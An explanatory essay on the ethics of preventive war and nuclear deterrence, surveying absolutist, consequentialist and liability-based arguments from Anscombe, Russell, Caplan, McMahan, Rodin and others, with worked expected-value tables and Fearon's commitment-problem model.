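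1. Choosing to kill the innocent is always wrong, because human life is good in itself and such a choice sets the will against that good.
2. Being willing to kill if something happens is morally the same as being willing to kill unconditionally.
3. The American deterrent includes a willingness to kill millions of innocent Soviet citizens if the Soviet Union attacks.
4. So the United States must give up the deterrent, whatever follows.

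Grisez supported the second premise with the example of a terrorist who is ready to blow up himself and others if a government refuses his demands. The terrorist hopes the threat will work and nobody will die, but morally he is already a murderer. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka disagreed with the premise, arguing that it can be right to form an intention as part of a threat even if carrying out that intention would be wrong.

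The third premise was partly a matter of record. Grisez cited the damage American planners had in view, such as killing 20 million people, or killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. Officials replied that they did not target civilians "as such". Grisez thought this made no difference, because civilian deaths were an essential part of the harm meant to frighten Soviet leaders and so could not be a side effect. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* questioned whether such deaths frightened them at all. Soviet governments had sacrificed huge numbers of their own people, and the reviewer suspected that they would care more about losing the military and political machinery that kept them in power. If so, a deterrent aimed at that machinery might not depend on killing civilians, although it would still kill a great many.

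The book also rejects bluffing as a way to keep the benefits of deterrence, according to its reviewer in The New York Review of Books. Even if a president has secretly decided never to fire, the submarine crews must really intend to obey an order to do so. Grisez had a similar answer to bishops who wanted to tolerate the deterrent until both sides disarmed. He argued that a government can tolerate someone else's wrongdoing but not its own, because it is the one choosing to do it.

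Finnis and his colleagues were unusually candid about the consequences. At best they expected "Finlandization", in which Western countries would keep their governments but defer to Moscow, and at worst the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. In his lecture *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, Grisez did not doubt that the Soviet Union would reduce the West to puppet status and might fight terrible wars to dominate rivals such as China. He called Soviet world domination a frightful evil that some people ought to be prepared to die to prevent. He also refused to say "better red than dead", because he thought the two could not be weighed on a common scale, and took "Better anything than mortal sin" as his own slogan.

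Disarming the West alone could lead to something worse than defeat. According to the Crisis reviewer, American nuclear forces also discouraged the Soviet Union from attacking China, so removing them would make nuclear war more likely. In 1982 the reviewer asked Thomas Gumbleton, a bishop who favoured one-sided disarmament, whether he would still favour it if it led to such a war, and got no answer. Finnis and his colleagues could consistently say that they would, since their conclusion does not depend on predicting what disarmament would lead to. But they could no longer describe the choice as one between suffering evil and doing it, because most of the suffering would fall on Chinese and Soviet people who had no say in the decision.

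Religious belief makes defeat easier to accept. Anscombe told Catholics who feared communism more than the bombing of cities that God had promised the Church could not fail, so they did not need to break his law to save it. Grisez compared Soviet rule in this world with punishment in the next. The prohibition doesn't require these beliefs, and many secular people accept it, but they have no assurance that anything valuable will survive defeat.

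### Objections to the argument from principle

The philosopher Jan Narveson made the most famous attack on pacifism in *Pacifism: A Philosophical Analysis* (1965), arguing that it is logically incoherent. Pacifists say that violence is wrong because everyone has a right not to suffer it. Narveson claimed that anyone who has a right must also have a right to use as much force as is needed to prevent others from violating it. He concluded that pacifists cannot consistently affirm the first right and deny the second. Reason's *The Perils of Pacifism* made the same charge in the context of the Cold War.

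The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre thinks pacifists are right to be unmoved by Narveson's argument. In *Jan Narveson, 'Pacifism'*, Fabre (2014) replies that a person can have a right without being entitled to use every means needed to defend it. Narveson assumed the opposite, which pacifists deny, so he needed an independent argument for it. His claim also leads to the absurd result that you would have a right to kill dozens of bystanders if that were the only way to stop someone from pinching your nose.

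Cheyney Ryan replied to Narveson in 1983 with a different account of what motivates pacifists. He argued that killing requires distance from the victim, and that pacifists are unable or unwilling to create it. His example was George Orwell, who held his fire in the Spanish Civil War when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers, because the man was so plainly a fellow creature. This describes well what many soldiers have felt, and it helps show that pacifists are sane. It is a weaker defense of pacifism itself, because it does not show that Orwell would have been wrong to shoot.

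Narveson's objection does not apply to Anscombe. She allowed rulers to kill attackers but not bystanders, and a right of self-defence does not imply a right to kill bystanders. A more modest version of his claim, that people may usually use proportionate force against an attacker when nothing else will work, is much harder to reject. Fabre notes that absolute pacifists still have to say what they would do if a murderer attacked their mother, and whether they would have fought in the Second World War. Most people find the absolute pacifist's answers very hard to believe, though these questions don't reveal a contradiction in the position.

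Anscombe complained that pacifism makes war worse. If people learn that all killing is equally wicked, and then decide that they can't avoid some killing, they have no reason to spare civilians. She compared this to a rule that honest people must own no property. People who kept their property would claim to accept the rule and swindle as much as they liked. Ryan objects that critics find it easier to blame an imaginary pacifist for such things than to blame Gandhi. Anscombe's evidence was also thin, because she traced the Allied policy of destroying German and Japanese cities largely to "villainous hatred" and the demand for unconditional surrender, neither of which came from pacifists.

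A more serious objection comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who agreed that deliberately killing innocent people is wrong but made an exception for extreme emergencies. He thought Britain faced one in the 1940s, when Nazi Germany threatened the existence of liberal civilisation. Finnis and his colleagues believed they could refute this exception by refuting consequentialism, the view that only results determine whether an act is right. The reviewer for the New York Review of Books agreed that Walzer's exception is untenable if consequentialism is false.

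The argument overlooks the view that people have rights which a slightly better total does not override but the survival of humanity does. This view is not consequentialist, because it forbids killing one person to save two. Its defenders have trouble saying where the threshold lies, and every government that wants to bomb a city will say the threshold has been reached. But a technology that could destroy a civilisation is the kind of danger for which people want an exception. The best reply for an opponent of preventive war is that Britain was already under attack when it bombed German cities in the Second World War, while a rival that is still building a weapon has created only a possible emergency.

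### The argument from ignorance

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, defends pacifism without an absolute prohibition. His argument has these steps.

1. The immediate harm that modern war does to innocent people is certain and enormous.
2. The long-run benefits of war are very hard to predict.
3. Killing innocent people is permissible only if there is good reason to be confident that the benefits will be much greater than the harm.
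4. So it is almost never permissible to go to war.

This pacifism is contingent, because a war with large and predictable benefits would pass the test. In *Pacifism Defended*, Caplan imagines that the only way to get rid of a school bully is to throw a grenade into a crowded classroom. In that case, everyone would put up with the bully. He thinks people judge wars more leniently because the bystanders in wars are foreigners.

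Russell's forecasts are good evidence for the second premise. In January 1948 he wrote that a war with Russia in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid utter ruin. That spring he told Marseille that such a war would devastate Western Europe for centuries. In November a listener at a London conference asked why he expected a quick victory, and he said that people who knew had told him atomic bombs would very quickly defeat the Russian war effort.

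Neither Russell nor his listener could check whether the West had the means to carry out the policy he was recommending. Lackey reports that the United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948, and that these figures were among the best-kept secrets of the period. The US air force might also have failed to deliver the bombs. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of its strategic bombers never got off the ground, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the following year, no bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey concludes that an atomic war in 1948 would have massacred innocent Russians and left the Red Army in control of continental Western Europe.

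The calculation in Russell's argument shows how much such ignorance matters. In the earlier example, an early war that killed 50 million people saved lives on balance only if *s* × *p* was more than 5 per cent. Suppose a government's advisers can say only that the chance of the later war (*p*) is between 2 and 30 per cent and the chance that an early war ends the danger for good (*s*) is between 20 and 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, but ranges this wide are realistic. The product could be anything from 0.4 to 24 per cent, so the government could not tell whether killing 50 million people would save lives on balance.

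Ryan also has a historical reason for doubt, which is that the Allies came to justify the First World War as a war that would end all wars, and it did not. He thinks the mistake was to blame war on something else, such as capitalism or evil rulers, that one last war could remove. He argues that wars mostly come from the institutions that prepare for them, and that people cannot end war by war, just as they cannot end slavery by enslaving people. The comparison is a little too neat, since the American Civil War did end slavery in the United States, and a war could remove a particular danger without abolishing war. But Ryan has a strong case against Russell's much larger hope that a war would produce a world government that would stop all later wars.

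The obvious objection to Caplan is that refusing to fight also has unpredictable results. Nobody in 1948 could foresee what would happen if the Soviet Union got the bomb, and one possibility was the death of hundreds of millions of people. If both choices are unpredictable, the uncertainty seems to cancel out, and governments are left to act on their best estimates. When waiting could end civilisation, even a vague probability of a few per cent may outweigh the other considerations.

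Caplan's third premise keeps the two kinds of ignorance from cancelling out by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes to kill, much as a surgeon who wants to remove a healthy-looking organ has to show that the operation is necessary. As a way of choosing the safer policy, this is just a bias towards inaction, and a harmful one when the danger is large. It makes much more sense as a limit on what a government may do to people who have not threatened anybody. The argument from ignorance therefore works best when combined with a claim from the argument from principle, that killing people needs a better justification than failing to save them.

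A second objection is that a country known to be pacifist will attract attackers. Caplan accepts that an attacker suffers more when its target fights back, but he argues that retaliation also makes the attacker angrier and more eager for revenge. Which effect is larger depends on the opponent. Anscombe thought that Finland had stayed free partly because its military preparations would have made conquering it difficult and unrewarding.

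The game of Chicken, which Russell made famous in a 1959 book on nuclear war, helps to explain the worry. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver would most like to drive straight on while the other swerves, then for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and least of all to crash. So a driver who knows that his opponent will swerve does best by driving straight on. Russell concluded that statesmen should stop playing. Lackey thinks Russell underestimated how hard it is to stop, because a country can find itself in the game without having chosen to play.

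But a government can refuse preventive war without promising to back down. It can keep an army, defend its territory and still decline to bomb a rival's laboratories, though it gives up the ability to frighten the rival out of building the weapon. The objection that refusing war invites attack therefore applies mainly to absolute pacifists, who renounce defence as well.

### The argument from recovery

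By the late 1950s Russell wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, but he had come to this view slowly. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, by Andrew Bone, shows that Russell still opposed any slackening of Western rearmament after both sides had the hydrogen bomb, and that he once credited both sides' nuclear weapons with preserving peace. Russell later said that Stalin's death in 1953 and the American test at Bikini in 1954 had changed his mind. Bone thinks Russell's growing hostility to the United States influenced him more than any warmth towards Moscow.

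His later case for accepting defeat has four steps.

1. A nuclear war could end the human race.
2. People can recover from conquest, even by a very cruel regime, but nobody can recover from extinction.
3. Giving up nuclear weapons would reduce the risk of extinction by more than enough to make up for the added risk of conquest.
4. So the West should disarm if it cannot get an agreement, even if this leads to communist rule.

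Russell defended this position in 1958 against the American philosopher Sidney Hook in the magazine *The New Leader*. He argued that communist rule would probably soften with time, as other tyrannies had, and that a bad century was better than human extinction. Hook replied that being willing to fight gave the West its best chance of keeping peace and freedom, and that announcing a readiness to surrender would encourage the Soviet Union to make demands. He also denied that survival was worth any sacrifice.

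Hook and Russell disagreed about values, but their disagreement about probabilities was probably more important. If Hook was right that a firm policy made war unlikely, Russell's third premise was false, and even someone who dreaded extinction above all should have supported deterrence. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) describes the general form of the argument. Someone who would rather be red than dead may prefer a policy that makes nuclear war less likely even though it makes Soviet domination more likely, but whether they should depends on how much each probability changes.

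In 1982, Douglas Lackey made a utilitarian version of the argument by comparing the expected deaths from different American policies. He argued that a Soviet nuclear attack on a disarmed United States would kill far fewer people than a war in which both sides used their arsenals, so disarmament could save lives on balance even if it made some kind of attack more likely. Kavka replied the following year that Lackey had underestimated the risks. He argued that disarmament might raise the risk of attack or nuclear blackmail enough to cancel the gain, and that a utilitarian also had to count the harm of Soviet domination.

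In his later article on Russell, Lackey looked for reasons to think that domination would be hard to achieve. He turned to a 1915 essay in which Russell imagined that England had disbanded its army and navy after training a generation in passive resistance. Germany would then have no pretext for war, and if it invaded anyway, it could hardly exploit the country. It might seize the rents of the idle rich, but Russell saw little value in how they used the money. Lackey pointed out that a country that gave up only its nuclear weapons could combine passive resistance with a conventional army, making occupation even harder. The plan depends on a rational conqueror who weighs gains against losses, but, as Lackey says, nuclear deterrence depends on rational opponents too.

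Later events supported the second premise. Grisez predicted that a victorious Soviet Union would face an unprecedented problem of management, and would have no enemies left to blame for its failure to create heaven on earth. The New York Review of Books's reviewer also thought that the Soviet system might collapse, although he warned against counting on it. It collapsed within a few years. Finnis and his colleagues had named the fate of Poland and Czechoslovakia as the worst outcome for the West. That fate lasted about forty years, and life went on in both countries during that time.

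### Permanent tyranny

The Polish example has a weakness, because there were still free countries outside the Soviet bloc. In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, Caplan, who defends pacifism on other grounds, argues that totalitarian regimes have ended largely because old leaders died and their successors lost faith in the system, partly through seeing how much richer and freer other countries were. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no such countries for comparison. Future technology could also solve the succession problem, for example by greatly lengthening a dictator's life, and better surveillance could catch dissenters before they organised.

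Caplan estimated about a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. The figure is a guess, but if conquest could be permanent, the second premise of the recovery argument is false in the cases that matter most.

The two dangers can still be compared. In an example with invented numbers, resisting a rival carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction, which would destroy all of the future's value. Submitting carries no risk of extinction but leads to conquest. Permanent conquest would destroy 80 per cent of the future's value, while the loss from temporary conquest would be small enough to ignore.

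| Chance that conquest becomes permanent | Expected loss from submitting | Expected loss from resisting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4% | 5% | Submit |
| 6.25% | 5% | 5% | Equal |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | Resist |

Submission is better than resistance until the chance that tyranny would be permanent reaches 6.25 per cent, which is the risk of extinction divided by the share of value that permanent tyranny would destroy. Small changes to the assumptions shift this threshold considerably. If permanent tyranny were worse than extinction, because most lives under it would be worse than no life at all, the loss could be more than 100 per cent. At 150 per cent, resistance would be better whenever the chance of permanence was above about 3.3 per cent. But resistance can fail. If it carried a further 2 per cent risk of ending in permanent tyranny, its expected loss under the original assumptions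 would rise to 6.6 per cent, and submission would be better whenever the chance of permanence was below 8.25 per cent.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few percentage points, so a government could not use the example to decide what to do. But it does show that Russell and Hook could have agreed completely about how bad extinction would be and still given opposite advice. It also shows that Russell needed to claim that conquest is *very likely* to be reversible, not just that it is reversible. He had better grounds for claiming this about the Soviet Union after Stalin than anyone would have about a ruler with a monopoly on some more powerful technology.

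The argument also depends heavily on timing. Lackey records that in 1945 Russell said he would prefer all the chaos of atomic war to worldwide rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. An atomic war in 1945 would have left survivors, but he feared that a hydrogen-bomb war would not, which explains why he seemed to tell Hook the opposite. When a war carries almost no risk of extinction, even a small chance of permanent tyranny makes resistance the better choice in the table. The argument from recovery is therefore a poor reason to refuse a preventive war against a rival that has no weapon able to end the human race, but a strong one if the rival already has such a weapon, even if it is not the one the war is meant to prevent.

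## Whether people may be killed to stop a threat that is not yet real

Lawyers and philosophers usually justify killing in war as self-defence, but most of the people a preventive war kills have not attacked anyone. Much of the debate is therefore about how early self-defence can begin.

### The law on imminent attack

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, who became American secretary of state in 1841, told Britain that it could justify the raid only by showing an instant and overwhelming need for self-defence, with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Martin Cook (2010), reviewing the essay collection *Preemption*, explains that lawyers kept the right to strike first this narrow because they feared that states would abuse a broader one.

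Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Taken literally, those words rule out even a strike on an army about to cross the border. *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (McMahan 2006) explains that many legal scholars accept the literal reading, while others think a state may preempt an imminent attack. Both groups agree that preventive war is illegal, although most authorities think the UN Security Council could authorise it.

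The 2002 US National Security Strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who could hide their weapons and use them without warning. Lawyers traditionally looked for visible signs of an imminent attack, such as an army mobilising. A terrorist with a pathogen gives no such sign, and the last good chance to stop him may come months before he acts. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, makes this argument in a clip from William Gildea's *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026), a podcast episode prompted by the war in Iran. She considers Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor a powerful example of preventive war and thinks that permitting such attacks used to be unwise. But individuals can now do damage that only states could do before, so she thinks governments can't always wait until an attack is imminent.

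McMahan objects that the strategy was a claim to a right of preventive war under a more respectable name. Still, Slaughter's argument has some merit. Imminence matters mostly as a sign that an attack will come and that only force will stop it. A weapon that gives no warning can make force necessary early, but it also makes it harder to know whether an attack is coming, so the lack of warning seems a poor reason to require less evidence.

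### Which threats justify striking first

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer proposed a looser test than Webster's, under which a state could strike first against a "sufficient threat". A threat was sufficient if the rival had shown a clear intention to injure the state, if it was preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger, and if waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk. Walzer used this test to defend Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and moved its army into Sinai.

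Advocates of preventive war usually rely on the last part of the test, because they argue that the chance to act will soon pass. Walzer thought this was not enough. If a state goes to war over hostility that is still only "prospective", he wrote, its victims will be soldiers engaged in "entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". A secret weapons programme may count as active preparation, but many governments build weapons to deter attack, so the programme alone does not show a clear intention to injure anyone.

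In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban rejects Walzer's appeal to rights. He argues from rule consequentialism, which judges a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it. If every state had a licence to attack any rival that might become dangerous, India and Pakistan would each have grounds to attack the other. Each would also know that the other had the same licence, which would give it another reason to strike first. Luban concludes that a general licence would make wars too frequent and too routine. He values the rule against using force first much more for preventing wars than for protecting state sovereignty.

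Luban makes an exception for serious threats from rogue states, by which he means militaristic states that have a violent ideology and a record of acting on it, and that are building the capacity to do great harm. Few states fit this description, so the exception should not produce many wars. He also excludes threats to another country's standard of living, and threats whose gravity does not depend on the threatening state's deliberate actions. This second limit is important for dangerous technologies because a country whose laboratories might release a pathogen by accident could endanger the whole world without meeting Luban's conditions for attack.

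The philosopher Henry Shue (2005) thought that Luban had "largely" defended the Bush administration's policy. That seems a little unfair, since Luban rejects the general licence, but his exception depends on who decides which states are rogues. McMahan points out that the administration accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening its enemies. Critics noticed that the same was true of the United States. Luban can reply that his criteria are stricter, but hostile governments will apply them to each other, and each will probably find that the other qualifies.

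The Oxford philosopher David Rodin doubts that anyone can settle the matter this way. He told Gildea that a rule allowing preventive war seems destabilising, but that there is little good evidence about its long-term effects and one can argue persuasively for the other side. His caution is reasonable, but Luban's argument about mutual fear does not require precise forecasts, only that some pairs of states distrust each other and would gain by striking first.

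### Preventive force under an institution

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) propose a way to allow early action while deterring abuse. They think an outright ban ignores the harm that may follow from doing nothing. Before attacking, a state would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review after the attack. If the review found that the state's claims were inaccurate or that it used too much force, the state would face penalties, which could include paying compensation and losing most of its say over any territory it had occupied.

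States that oppose the attack also face sanctions if the review finds that they were wrong to object. A powerful country might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it could put assets in escrow beforehand. It might also try to veto the findings, so the Security Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, which would remove the veto. If the Council blocked an attack, the state that proposed it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

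A government that stakes its own money is more believable than one that only asks for trust, and the scheme would penalise a state whose evidence proved false, as American evidence about Iraq did. But while the reviewers could search a captured factory for weapons, they could not observe whether the rival would have used them. Publishing the evidence beforehand would also warn the rival to move its equipment. And the states most able to fight preventive wars have the least reason to accept such penalties. More than twenty years after Buchanan and Keohane proposed the scheme, no such institution exists.

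A fair procedure would also not settle whether the people killed in the attack had done anything to lose their right to life. The political scientist Michael Doyle proposed new laws and institutions for threats that are serious but not imminent. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan agreed with most of these proposals but objected that Doyle had largely overlooked a moral constraint concerning who is responsible for the threat.

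### How people become liable

In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* (2013), McMahan lists four possible justifications for killing someone on purpose: the person deserves to die, has consented, is liable to attack, or must be killed to prevent a much greater evil. McMahan quickly sets aside desert and consent, because the victims of a preventive war have not yet done the harm and have not agreed to die.

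How many people someone may kill to stop a threat depends on whether liability or necessity justifies the killing. A defender may kill several liable attackers to save one victim. People who are not liable keep their rights, so anyone who kills them as a side effect must save more people than he kills, and substantially more if he kills them as a means. A killing justified by necessity still wrongs the victims, and the killer owes compensation where possible.

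In traditional just war theory, soldiers are liable to attack because they pose a threat. McMahan notes in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), following Thomas Nagel, that "innocent" in this tradition means currently harmless. He argues that this creates a dilemma over surprise attacks. The tradition also holds that soldiers do no wrong if they attack only military targets, even in an unjust war. But soldiers on their home base in peacetime threaten nobody, so either pilots who bomb them are killing innocent people, or soldiers can be liable without posing a threat.

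A traditional theorist could say that soldiers become liable to be killed when war begins. McMahan calls this "moral alchemy", since attackers could then take away their victims' rights just by starting a war. He seems right, because a sleeping soldier's right to life should not depend on whether another government calls its missile attack a war.

McMahan thinks people become liable by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, which can happen long before an attack. He imagines that you will be paralysed next week, and that an old enemy has written a detailed plan to kill you then. The police don't believe you, and you cannot get treatment anywhere else. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now.

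In another example, a five-year-old boy has genes that give him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. McMahan thinks that confining him for life might be permissible but would wrong him, because he has done nothing. The boy is not liable, even though the chance of future harm may be higher than in the paralysis case. A high probability of future harm is therefore not enough to make someone liable, though it can matter to a justification from necessity.

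Rodin agrees that liability does not depend on how soon the harm will arrive. He described to Gildea a machine that kills its victim a year after someone pulls a lever. If the victim will have no later chance to stop the machine, the victim may act against the attacker straight away. Rodin contrasts this with the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes that clairvoyants have foreseen. Many of them have not even formed an intention to do wrong. He thinks that even a very reliable prediction does not permit killing someone in defence until that person has taken a step towards the attack.

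McMahan may go further. He argues that merely intending to murder someone can make a person liable, because the intention makes the victim's death more likely. In his 2013 essay he extends this to someone still seriously considering murder. If that person's deliberations raise the victim's risk of being murdered from almost nothing to 10 per cent, McMahan does not see why the victim should bear that risk. He admits this has little practical importance, because nobody can detect an intention alone. On his view, the possibility that the person will decide not to kill also counts for very little.

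### A bomb-maker, a conscript and an engineer

A man is assembling a bomb in a locked house and plans to use it on his neighbours next month. McMahan and Rodin would both consider him liable, because he has formed a plan and started to carry it out. The danger also seems to meet Walzer's test if waiting would make it much greater. The neighbours still may not kill him if the police can arrest him. But the case for killing him is strong if no police force can get in, as is often true between states, and killing him is the only way to stop the bomb.

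But in the example, we already know what the man intends. If he were instead building the bomb to deter neighbours he feared, they would have much less reason to think he would use it. They might still object to the danger, but his work on the bomb would no longer prove that he was planning a murder. A state that builds a nuclear weapon is often more like this second man. If the bomb-maker has children asleep upstairs, they do not share his liability, so blowing up the house would need a separate justification based on necessity.

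The conscript asleep in barracks is a much harder case. In 2006 McMahan thought that conscripts who knew nothing of their government's plans bore very little responsibility for them, so an attack on them would have to meet a very strict test of proportionality. By 2013 he was more willing to hold soldiers liable, on three conditions:

1. The soldier chose to join the military, even if under pressure.
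2. The soldier would obey an order to fight an unjust war.
3. The government will soon give that order unless someone prevents it.

McMahan compares the soldier to a careful driver whose car swerves towards a pedestrian after a freak accident. The driver is not to blame, but she chose to do something that carried a small risk of killing someone. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to survive. Most conscripts also have some choice, even if the alternative is prison, and they know that armies often fight unjust wars. Pressure reduces their responsibility, but only conscripts who had no choice at all are free of it. Schoolchildren who expect to be called up later are not liable, because they have not chosen anything yet.

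Many people will find this too harsh on the driver, and even harsher on an eighteen-year-old who joined the army to avoid prison. But even if McMahan is right, his conditions rarely fit a preventive war against a weapons programme. His example is a Syrian army unit that will receive orders in the morning to attack neighbourhoods in Hama. Someone could attack the unit during the night, before it did any harm. A government that is five years from building a weapon, and may want it only for protection, is not about to order such an attack. Many of its current soldiers will also have left the army by the time the weapon is ready.

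McMahan replies that the deaths of a few soldiers who would never have fought could be a side effect of attacking the others. He compares them to a few civilian hostages whom enemy troops have dressed in uniform. A pilot who bombs the troops does not intend to kill the hostages, even though he cannot tell them from the troops. This reply is plausible when nearly everyone in the barracks is about to take part in an atrocity, but when hardly anyone is, the pilot has no liable group to aim at.

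The leaders who plan a war of aggression are the people most responsible for the plan. McMahan assumed that they were not usually feasible or suitable targets. States can now sometimes reach them, as the United States and Israel did in February 2026 when their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Targeting leaders makes it easier to avoid the problem of the sleeping conscript, but attackers still have to show that the leaders were planning an unjust attack, and their strikes usually kill other people too.

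On Rodin's account, an engineer who designs a reactor that will mostly produce electricity, or software that will mostly help hospitals, keeps her rights because she has taken no step towards an attack. McMahan, however, says that good motives and good evidence protect soldiers from blame but not from liability if their government is in fact preparing an unjust war. The same reasoning could count against an engineer whose government secretly wants her work for a weapon.

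There are good reasons to treat her differently. She has not promised to obey orders to kill, and other people must make several more decisions before her work harms anyone. If such a distant contribution made her liable to be killed, it would be hard to explain why the people who supply the laboratory with electricity or fund it through their taxes were not. An engineer who learns that the project is meant for an unjust attack and carries on is much more like the bomb-maker. But bombing the laboratory would also kill colleagues who know nothing about the attack.

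An attack on buildings avoids most of this difficulty if they are empty. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case for Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. After Iran failed to destroy the reactor, an official Baghdad newspaper wrote that it was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy", and Israel believed that it could not bomb the reactor safely once it was running. The raid took place on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away. The usual count is that it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, though McMahan says that it caused no casualties. His argument may still hold, but he would have to justify those eleven deaths, and the French civilian was probably no more liable than the engineer in the example.

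### When a civilisation is at stake

The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, whom McMahan quotes, allowed no exception for large stakes. He argued that a prince may not use the sword against his own subjects unless they have done wrong, and so may not use it against foreigners who have done no wrong. He concluded that the only just cause for war is harm already inflicted. Anscombe was more willing to let states strike first, but she shared his absolute ban on deliberately killing the innocent. Under that ban, it would be wrong to kill the sleeping conscript even to save a civilisation.

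On a threshold view, the prohibition is overridden when enough lives are at stake. McMahan doubts that many preventive wars could meet this standard. Because the harm they would prevent is speculative, he thinks only a "near-apocalyptic" harm could outweigh the killing by enough. Randall Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, also thinks preventive war could be moral, but only in relatively rare cases.

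The absolute view is very hard to accept in the most extreme case. If killing one conscript were certain to save everyone else on Earth, and nothing else could, most people would think it permissible, though terrible. Its defenders can reply that governments never have such certainty. That is a good reason to distrust governments that claim an exception, but it does not show that the exception is wrong in principle.

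Anyone applying a threshold must still account for uncertainty. Suppose that an attacker must expect to save at least 100 lives for every non-liable person he kills, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The table gives the minimum chance of averting the catastrophe needed to justify each attack, which is *s* × *p* in the sum used for Russell's argument.

| People killed who are not liable | Chance of averting the catastrophe needed |
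|---|---|
| 100 | About 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 million | 1.25% |
| 50 million | 62.5% |

A ratio of 100 to 1 would rule out a war that killed 50 million people unless the attacker had good reason to be confident of averting the catastrophe. But it would permit a raid that killed 100 people even if the probability of averting the catastrophe was too small for anyone to check. If the attacker also counts the future generations whose births the catastrophe would prevent, the required probability is smaller still, and the threshold restrains hardly anyone who is willing to describe the danger as a threat to civilisation.

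Any threshold gives governments a reason to exaggerate. The larger the disaster they predict, the less likely it has to be to meet the threshold, so leaders with weak evidence have the most to gain by predicting the end of the world. They may be sincere, since, as McMahan observes, citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they make are just. He also warns that once states accept prevention as a just cause, aggressors can use it as a pretext for almost any war.

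One remedy is to require a minimum probability as well as a large stake. A government might have to show at least an even chance that the catastrophe would happen without an attack, however many lives it said were in danger. This would block wars based on remote possibilities, but it would also forbid a small raid to remove a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, which many people would find absurd. Setting the minimum lower would permit the raid but make abuse easier. Shue faced a similar problem when he set conditions for an early military attack. Byrne called these conditions "unrealizable" in a review of the collection in which they appeared.

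A better solution may be to keep the legal ban on preventive war while accepting that breaking it could, in an extreme case, be morally right. Leaders who believed that civilisation was about to end could act illegally and submit to a review like the one Buchanan and Keohane proposed. The risk of punishment might deter leaders who were only using that claim as an excuse, but not those who were sure they were saving the world. This deterrent works less well against leaders of powerful countries, who can usually avoid being tried.

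## Why rivals may fight before the weapon exists, and whether threats can prevent it

Two governments that would both prefer peace can still fight over a weapon that neither has finished. This is puzzling because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they could divide the disputed territory or influence to match that outcome and avoid the destruction. James Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. He argued that rational leaders fail to reach it mainly because they hide their true strength and resolve from each other, or because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

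Preventive war is mostly a problem of trust. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its future strength, but no court or police force can make it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose states A and B must divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes, and the war costs each side 0.1 per period. A would win today with probability 0.8. War is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period to A and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period to B, or 1.4 and 0.2 in total. If the balance of power stayed the same, they could easily avoid fighting. Splitting each prize 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B would give them 1.6 and 0.4 in total, more than either would get from war.

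Now suppose that B is building a weapon that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.2 tomorrow. B could then get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will demand at least 0.7, leaving A at most 0.3. Even if B hands over all of today's prize, A can get at most 1.3 from peace, compared with 1.4 from war, so A attacks. Both sides would gain if B could bind itself to keep taking only 0.2, but B will have no reason to keep that promise tomorrow, and A knows it.

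| A's chance of winning tomorrow | Cost of war to each side, per period | Value to A of war now | Most A can get from peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | A attacks |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | A bargain exists |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | A bargain exists |

More generally, let *x* be A's chance of winning today, *y* its chance tomorrow and *c* the cost of war per period. A attacks if 2(*x* − *c*) is greater than 1 + *y* + *c*. If A's chance will fall from 0.8 today to 0.2 tomorrow, A attacks only if *c* is below about 0.13, so raising the cost of war from 0.10 to 0.14 would prevent the attack.

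Fear of damaging retaliation can therefore remove the motive for preventive war, even if the rival will become much stronger. The retaliation need not involve the new weapon. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, but the strategists who advised Russell expected its army to overrun Western Europe if war came.

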